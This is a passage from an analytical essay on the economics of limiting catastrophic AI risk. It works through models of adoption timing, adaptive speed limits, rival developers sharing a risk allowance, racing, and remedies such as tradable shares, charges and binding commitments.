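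It also depends on the damage being large. In sectors where the damage is smaller than the technology's output, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth justifies more adoption. Gradual adoption is still best there, since a sector can avoid temporary losses by waiting until the new technology is much better than the old one. If the damage is uncertain, even a small chance of large damage justifies a longer delay.

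The illustration applies poorly to extinction. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the disaster is equally likely no matter how many sectors use the technology, so slow adoption limits the damage without making a disaster less likely. They also assume that people survive the disaster and can act on what they have learned. Both assumptions fit harms such as disinformation or cyberattacks better than extinction caused by deployment itself.

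When firms bear only part of the damage, they adopt the technology too quickly, and sectors sometimes adopt it in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A separate tax for each sector could correct both problems, but a uniform tax cannot change the order in which sectors adopt. Where regulators cannot set separate taxes, they could ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until it seems safe enough.

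### Learning from tests or from use

The figures in the table rest on the assumption that the society keeps learning about the technology's dangers during the first 9 or 18 years, when no sector has adopted it. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, questions this assumption. If harm shows up only when people use AI, the society learns nothing about those dangers by waiting.

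Gans compares "lab learning", which needs no adoption, with learning by doing, in which the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of AI that society has adopted. The next table applies Gans's two-period model with a benefit of 1 in each period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 4. The second period counts 10 per cent less than the first, and lab tests expose half of all harmful technologies. The entries show how much of the AI society should adopt in the first period.

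| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning by doing, reversible | Learning by doing, irreversible | Lab learning, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | All | All | 69% | None |
| 28% | None | All | 42% | None |
| 35% | None | All | None | None |

When adoption is reversible, the society should adopt AI even at a 35 per cent chance of harm and an expected first-period loss of 0.4, because it can keep using AI if it proves harmless and stop otherwise. When adoption is irreversible, learning by doing makes an optimistic society more cautious and can make a slightly pessimistic one more willing to adopt. Lab learning is never a reason to adopt sooner.

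Gans's manuscript overstates how pessimistic a society can be and still adopt irreversible AI in order to learn. For these values, its formula puts the limit at about 33 per cent, but above about 29 per cent the society would do better to adopt nothing.

Suppose nobody can find out whether the system uses 1 or 7 points without deploying it, and the society permanently deploys it to a tenth of its users as a trial, with a tenth of the benefit and the risk. If this trial always reveals the answer, it is worth 1.45, compared with 1 for full deployment. But if the chance of exposing a dangerous system equals the share of users in the trial, as in Gans's model, the best trial covers five sixths of all users and is worth only 1.04. A small trial is therefore nearly useless unless a few users are enough to reveal the danger.

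Gans focuses mainly on job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity threats, and argues that laboratory tests can miss harms that depend on how people respond to AI. This is a good reason to learn from real use when society can repair the damage. The argument is much weaker for catastrophes, because the most convincing evidence of danger would be the catastrophe itself. Real use could still help if it produced reliable warning signs before a catastrophe occurred.

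Gans also recommends funding several approaches to building AI. If the dominant approach proves harmful, a society with a developed alternative can switch more easily. This makes adoption more reversible, which reduces the need to wait.

### An adaptive speed limit

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models an AI firm that chooses how far to develop or deploy a technology in each period and cannot return to a lower level. The firm and the regulator learn both from the technology's use and from the passage of time, but the firm may learn more. The firm also has more to gain from success than society does, or less to lose from failure.

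The regulator doesn't know what the firm has learned or exactly what it wants. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore look for the policy with the highest expected benefit to society in the worst case. Their answer is an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator works out how far it would take the technology if it were in charge, given what it knows, and forbids the firm to go further. The firm may go more slowly without penalty. The regulator updates the limit as evidence arrives.

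No policy can guarantee more than this, because the firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, and then the regulator can do no better than its own preferred plan. The harder part of the proof shows that society never does worse on average when the firm stays below the limit. Since the firm is more willing to take risks than society is, anything that persuades the firm to hold back would also persuade society.

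In the example with 1 or 7 points, the speed limit forbids deployment this year and allows it next year if the system turns out to use 1 point. This is worth an average of 1.5, whatever the firm already knows. Suppose instead that the regulator lets the firm decide, and the firm already knows how many points the system uses. A firm that bears all of the expected harm would deploy only a 1-point system, for an average of 2. A firm that bears a tenth of the harm would deploy in either case, for an average of 1. The speed limit is worth 0.5 less than leaving the decision to the first firm and 0.5 more than leaving it to the second.

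Koh and Sanguanmoo considered only learning by doing in their earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), and recommended a fixed tax on development up to a hard quota. When information also arrives over time, the limit has to depend on the date as well as the level of technology. They note that a speed limit can also allow time to make the technology safer, and their results still hold when it does.

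The guarantee holds whatever the firm knows or wants, but it does not protect against the regulator's own mistakes. If the regulator wrongly believes that the 7-point system uses 1 point, it will set a limit that allows deployment. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limit and how to enforce it.

They also prove, assuming a finite number of technology levels, that among the policies with the best guarantee, only the adaptive speed limit never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it later. With a fixed total allowance, a society that has survived may want to grant itself a new one. The speed limit avoids this problem by letting the regulator decide afresh in each period whether more risk is worthwhile, but it therefore puts no upper limit on total risk.

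## Rival developers drawing on one allowance

A single planner can save part of the risk allowance for later. A developer with rivals cannot count on doing so, because another developer may use that part first. Economists have studied this problem in fishing. *The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980) models two participants, such as two countries, that catch fish from one stock. The fish they leave determine the size of next year's stock. Each participant bases its catch on the current size of the stock, not on what the other did before.

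In an invented example of this kind, each country's yearly benefit is the logarithm of its catch, and benefits a year away count 5 per cent less than benefits now. The sea can hold a stock of 1, and if the countries leave y, the stock grows to √y by the next year. A single owner would catch 52.5 per cent of the fish each year, and the stock would settle at 0.475. Two rivals together catch 69 per cent, and the stock settles at 0.31. In the long run, the rivals catch 14 per cent less fish than the single owner because they leave so few to breed. This happens even though neither country is careless, because each keeps every extra fish it catches now but gets only part of the benefit from any fish it leaves.

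The same problem arises with resources that do not regrow. *Dynamic Games in the Economics of Natural Resources* (Long, 2010) describes companies that siphon gas from neighbouring fields, and oil that seeps from one owner's land to another's. It also reviews models in which the shared resource is the effectiveness of an antibiotic or pesticide. Each farmer who sprays makes pests slightly more resistant on everyone's land, but takes little account of the other farms. A risk allowance is similar, since a developer gets most of the commercial benefit of the risk it takes and leaves less of the allowance for everyone.

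### How three developers spend 10.5 points

Let S be the unspent allowance and h the yearly hazard that one developer adds. Suppose each developer's yearly benefit is the logarithm of its own hazard, so a little more hazard brings a marginal benefit of 1/h. If all developers spend a fixed fraction of S each year, a developer's future benefits are worth (1/δ)·ln S plus a constant, where δ is the discount rate. Leaving a little more in the allowance is therefore worth 1/(δS) to that developer. On its best plan, the two are equal:

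1/h = 1/(δS), so h = δS.

A single planner with the same benefits would also spend δS a year. But if N developers each spend that much, the total is NδS. With three developers, a δ of 5 per cent and a 10 per cent allowance, yearly hazard starts at 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.5 under a single planner. Half the allowance is gone after 4.6 years instead of 13.9. A fourth developer would raise the starting rate to 2.1 points and shorten the time to 3.5 years.

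With logarithmic benefits, where the curvature (η) is 1, rivals don't make each developer spend faster, because two effects cancel. Rivals take part of whatever a developer saves, which is a reason to save less. But they also leave it with a smaller allowance later, which makes each remaining unit more valuable. For other curvatures, each developer spends a fraction δ/(1 − N(1 − η)) of the remainder each year.

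| Benefit curvature (η) | Starting rate, one planner | Starting rate, three developers | Half spent, one planner | Half spent, three developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.70 points | 6.3 points | 10.4 years | 1.2 years |
| 1 | 0.53 | 1.58 | 13.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 27.7 years | 18.5 years |

Rivalry does the most damage when a developer can use a lot of hazard in one year without losing much benefit. With three developers and a curvature of two thirds or less, the formula gives no solution, because each developer would always want to spend faster than the others. This is a known difficulty with these models, and *On the Oligopolistic Extraction of Non-renewable Common-Pool Resources* (1986) challenged several earlier claims that an equilibrium exists. Other models have too many equilibria. Long reports that McMillan and Sinn found infinitely many, most of them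 with excessive extraction.

If everyone keeps to the limit, the total risk is 10.5 points whether or not the developers compete, and the loss from rivalry comes only from bad timing. That loss is still large. With η = 1, three rivals sharing 10.5 points do only as well, by their own valuation, as three coordinated developers would with 4.3 points.

### How long the developers commit

These results assume that developers can change their plans at any moment. Reinganum and Stokey (1981), in *Oligopoly Extraction of a Nonrenewable Common Property Resource*, drew attention to how long the owners of a shared deposit can commit to a plan. Suppose each developer publishes a schedule that it can never change, and the schedules together stay within the allowance. A developer that saves a point then knows that no rival will take it, so each developer spreads its own part over time as a single planner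 would.

The next table shows what happens if three developers fix their schedules for a limited period and then choose again, with δ at 5 per cent and η at 1.

| Length of commitment | Starting rate, points a year | Half spent after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.58 | 4.6 years |
| 1 year | 1.44 | 4.9 years |
| 10 years | 0.88 | 7.1 years |
| 30 years | 0.62 | 11.1 years |
| For ever | 0.53 | 13.9 years |

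One-year commitments achieve almost nothing, because any developer can draw on the remaining allowance once the year ends. Even a ten-year commitment leaves the starting rate well above the planner's. AI companies have changed their published safety thresholds within a few years, so the shorter commitments near the top of the table are more realistic.

### What a race adds

In the fishing model, the only thing a country gains from being first is the fish. AI developers may also compete for a lasting commercial or military lead, and a catastrophe that one of them causes would harm them all. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) modelled a race in which each developer decides once how much safety to give up for speed. Developers have less reason to be careful when coming first is more valuable.

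Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even the risk of an enormous catastrophe may not restrain such a race. Suppose either of two developers can deploy a system at a cost of 10. The system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in which each developer loses 500. Otherwise, the first to deploy it wins a prize of V. Deploying first is worth 0.9V − 50 − 10 on average. Letting the rival deploy first is worth −50, because the loser faces the same risk but cannot win the prize. Both options include the expected loss of 50, so it does not affect which one is better.

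| Deployment is worthwhile for | Prize needed | Prize needed if the catastrophe costs each developer 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A developer whose rival would otherwise deploy | 11 | 11 |
| A developer with no rival | 67 | 122 |
| A planner who counts both developers' losses | 122 | 233 |

Tan calls the range between the first two rows the "suicide region" because developers in that range deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. A worse catastrophe makes the region larger.

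Tan's comparison assumes that if one developer holds back, the other deploys. With a prize of 50, a developer expects −15 if it deploys, −50 if only its rival deploys, and 0 if neither does. It should therefore do whatever it expects its rival to do. The size of the catastrophe matters again once both developers can hold back. Tan recognises that other researchers have found stable cooperation in such cases, but argues that this finding applies only before a race has begun. That seems too pessimistic as long as both developers can still wait and each can see what the other is doing.

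A developer's confidence in its own safety work makes the race worse. If it thinks its system carries a 10 per cent risk and its rival's carries 20 per cent, letting the rival deploy means an expected loss of 100. The developer would then prefer to deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing, and in this case a larger potential catastrophe strengthens that preference.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose when to stop advancing their technology for good. Only the leader's progress creates hazard, so a firm that catches up uses none of the allowance itself, but it gives the leader a reason to go further. If the hazard keeps rising and each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both eventually stop, but possibly far too late.

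In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with time in years, the hazard starts at 20 points a year and grows continuously at 40 per cent a year. Progress raises a firm's profits at 30 per cent a year, and pulling ahead of an equal rival adds another 50 percentage points to that rate by winning its customers. Two firms that could agree on a stopping date would ignore the second gain, because it only moves customers from one firm to the other, and would stop when the hazard reached 30 points a year, after taking 25 points in total. Without an agreement, they continue until the hazard reaches 80 points a year, taking 150 points in total, which means a 78 per cent chance of catastrophe.

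### How much faster three labs go

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies similar reasoning to AI Futures Project's scenario of three companies, 18 months of development and a 75 per cent risk. If the labs followed a common rule that served their joint interest, they would accept another month of delay whenever it removed at least 0.25 points of hazard. A lab racing the others would accept it only if it removed at least 8.3 points. About 0.5 points of the difference arise because each lab counts only a third of the hazard it adds, and about 7.5 because delay lowers its chance of winning the prize.

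| Arrangement | Months of development | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two labs race | 28 | 53% |
| Three labs race | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five labs race | 15 | 81% |
| Three labs, but speed wins no prize | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 30 | 47% |

The common rule stays within a 10 per cent allowance even though it leaves out the losses of everyone outside the labs, but it takes over four years longer than the race. If a foreign rival limits the delay to one year, even the best common rule uses more than 60 percentage points of risk.

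Gan's figures are weak evidence that the prize is the main cause of racing. Gan set the strength of the competition so that three labs would race at the assumed speed, so the prize had to account for whatever the other incentives could not. The prize's share also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the prize first closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule. If each lab first counts all the hazard it adds, removing the prize closes only 39 per cent. If the full-speed risk is instead 25 per cent, the average across the two orders is 44 per cent.

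The table also assumes that adding labs creates no extra hazard unless labs go faster. When Gan assumes that each new lab does add hazard, the existing labs sometimes slow down, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, with up to five labs. The new labs in these cases bring their own computing power. According to Gan, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) instead consider a fixed pool of resources and find that dividing it among more developers shifts those resources towards speed. A government that breaks up a large AI company could therefore increase the risk even if total computing power stays the same.

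### Fixed shares

The simplest remedy is to divide the allowance into separate accounts, for example 3.5 points for each of three developers. No developer can then take what another saves, so with η = 1 each spends 5 per cent of its own account a year. Together they start by spending 0.53 points a year, as the single planner does. This matches the result for competing mine owners, which also depends on well-defined property rights (Sinn 1984, *Common Property Resources, Storage Facilities and Ownership Structures*).

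Developers with separate accounts still have a reason to race. Suppose each faces a 10 per cent chance every year that a rival wins and makes its remaining points worthless. This adds 10 percentage points to its discount rate, so it uses 15 per cent of its account a year. Together, the three developers are then back to using 1.6 points. To prevent this, a regulator would have to issue shares valid only in particular years, and so set the schedule as well as the total.

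The regulator must also measure how much hazard each developer has added since the start. This is especially difficult if the danger comes from interactions between several companies' systems. If only the leader's progress is dangerous, as Fudenberg and Koh assume, the leader uses up its share while a rival that copies it a few months later uses none of its own. Fixed shares would then reward developers for following, which might slow the race but could also leave nobody willing to go first.

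A new entrant leaves the total allowance unchanged only if its points come from the other developers or from a reserve. If the government gives a fourth developer its own 3.5 points, the allowance grows to 14. Taking points from existing accounts can make their owners spend faster. With η at 0.5, a developer that expects to lose 5 per cent of its account to entrants each year will spend 15 per cent annually instead of 10. A reserve avoids this, but to set its size the regulator has to guess how many entrants there will be.

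### Tradable shares

If developers can trade their points, the allowance can move to whoever gains most from it. A developer who values its last point at 80 could sell it to one who values it at 150, and any price in between would leave both better off. New developers would have to buy points from existing holders, so the total would stay the same and the price would rise.

However, a point's value to a buyer may differ from its value to society. Suppose 100 of the 150 comes from taking the prize away from a rival. The point then creates only 50 of new benefit, and selling it moves it from a better use to a worse one. A leading developer might also buy points just to keep others out. That would reduce the pressure to race but give one company a monopoly.

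Trading also makes measurement errors more serious. Suppose a developer has used 3 of its 3.5 points, but the official estimate is 1. It can then sell 2.5 points when it has only 0.5 left. If the buyer uses these on top of its own full allowance, the two developers exceed their combined limit by 2 points. Without trading, the seller might never have used the points it sold. A regulator would therefore need a reliable estimate of a seller's past hazard before each sale.

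### A price on hazard

A regulator could instead charge developers for each point they use. With η = 1, a charge that rises by 5 per cent a year can make three developers follow the planner's schedule. The right starting charge depends on how much the developers gain from taking risk, so the regulator has to estimate benefits as well as hazard.

A fixed schedule of charges does not limit total risk. If a fourth developer enters with the same benefits as the others, yearly hazard rises by a third, from 0.53 to 0.70 points at the start, and the total eventually reaches 14 points instead of 10.5. To prevent this, the regulator would have to raise the charge by a third as soon as the developer entered. With shares, the price of a point would rise automatically.

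Tan proposes something close to a charge, in which a developer deposits money before deployment and loses it if the system is unsafe. In the earlier example, a deposit of 1,000, twice each developer's loss from the catastrophe, would raise the prize needed for deployment from 11 to the planner's 122. Tan admits that no company or government could pay a deposit of twice the cost of a global catastrophe. But in Tan's formula the developer loses the deposit only 10 per cent of the time, so a charge of 100 on every deployment would have the same effect and be easier to collect. If assessors put the risk at 3 per cent instead of 10, the charge would fall to 30. The charge would be much larger if it covered everyone's losses and not just the two developers'.

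Tan's other remedy is to share the prize. In the example, the loser would need about 45 per cent of it for deployment to match the planner's benchmark. Gan describes a more radical remedy, which removes the prize by having all labs publish their capability findings immediately. Nobody can then get ahead, and each lab's work adds to a hazard that it fully shares, so in the model the labs slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, publication takes time, and foreign rivals can read the findings too.

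### Binding commitments

Some AI companies say they would slow down together. Fudenberg and Koh quote an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Their willingness depended on every competitor pausing, which has not happened, and neither man said in the exchange what his company would do if a rival cheated.

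In September 2026, six companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan points out that the accord is voluntary and provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, even if the accord led every lab to raise safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, racing labs would speed up in response, and the risk would fall only from 75 to 54 per cent. If the labs also followed a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4 per cent.

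In the same model, one lab slowing down alone reduces the risk only a little. If one of the three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two slow only slightly, and the risk falls to 57 per cent. This drop is about a quarter of what it would be if the rule bound all three.

A commitment to pause can be enforced without measuring hazard. In Gan's comparison of pacing rules, inspectors of a complete pause have to check that no computing power goes into training or improving models, while a ceiling on risk requires an estimate of the hazard itself. But inspectors checking for a pause don't learn how much of the allowance each developer has already used, so a pause alone cannot enforce a limit on total risk.

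Faster detection usually makes commitments easier to keep, but Fudenberg and Koh found that slightly better monitoring can be worse than none if firms distrust each other. In one example, again with time in years, each firm thinks its rival has only about an 8 per cent chance of ever stopping. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 years on average to reach the rival, the firms may still agree to stop together. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 years, they always race, because each prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. If it takes less than about 0.6 years, stopping becomes possible again, because a firm that stops first can expect a willing rival to follow soon.

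Members of an agreement may also be tempted to leave it. In the shared-allowance model with η = 1, if one of three members leaves and the other two keep coordinating, the one that leaves gains as much as it would from staying with a 10 per cent larger allowance. If the other two respond by racing as well, it loses as much as it would from staying with a 59 per cent smaller allowance. *The Great Fish War* (1982), a working paper subtitled *A Cooperative Solution*, examines whether threats of this kind can keep fishing countries cooperating. But everyone would do better to resume cooperation than to carry out the threat, so Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, looks for threats that the parties would not want to renegotiate. Hannesson (1997), in *Fishing as a Supergame*, found that for highly mobile fish stocks, such threats can sustain cooperation only among a fairly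 small number of participants.

New developers make this harder, because an agreement does not bind those who never signed it. Suppose three developers coordinate and together spend 5 per cent of the remaining allowance each year. If a fourth enters independently and spends another 5 per cent, half of the allowance is gone in 6.9 years instead of 13.9. The newcomer also uses as much as the three members combined, so each member has a reason to regret joining.
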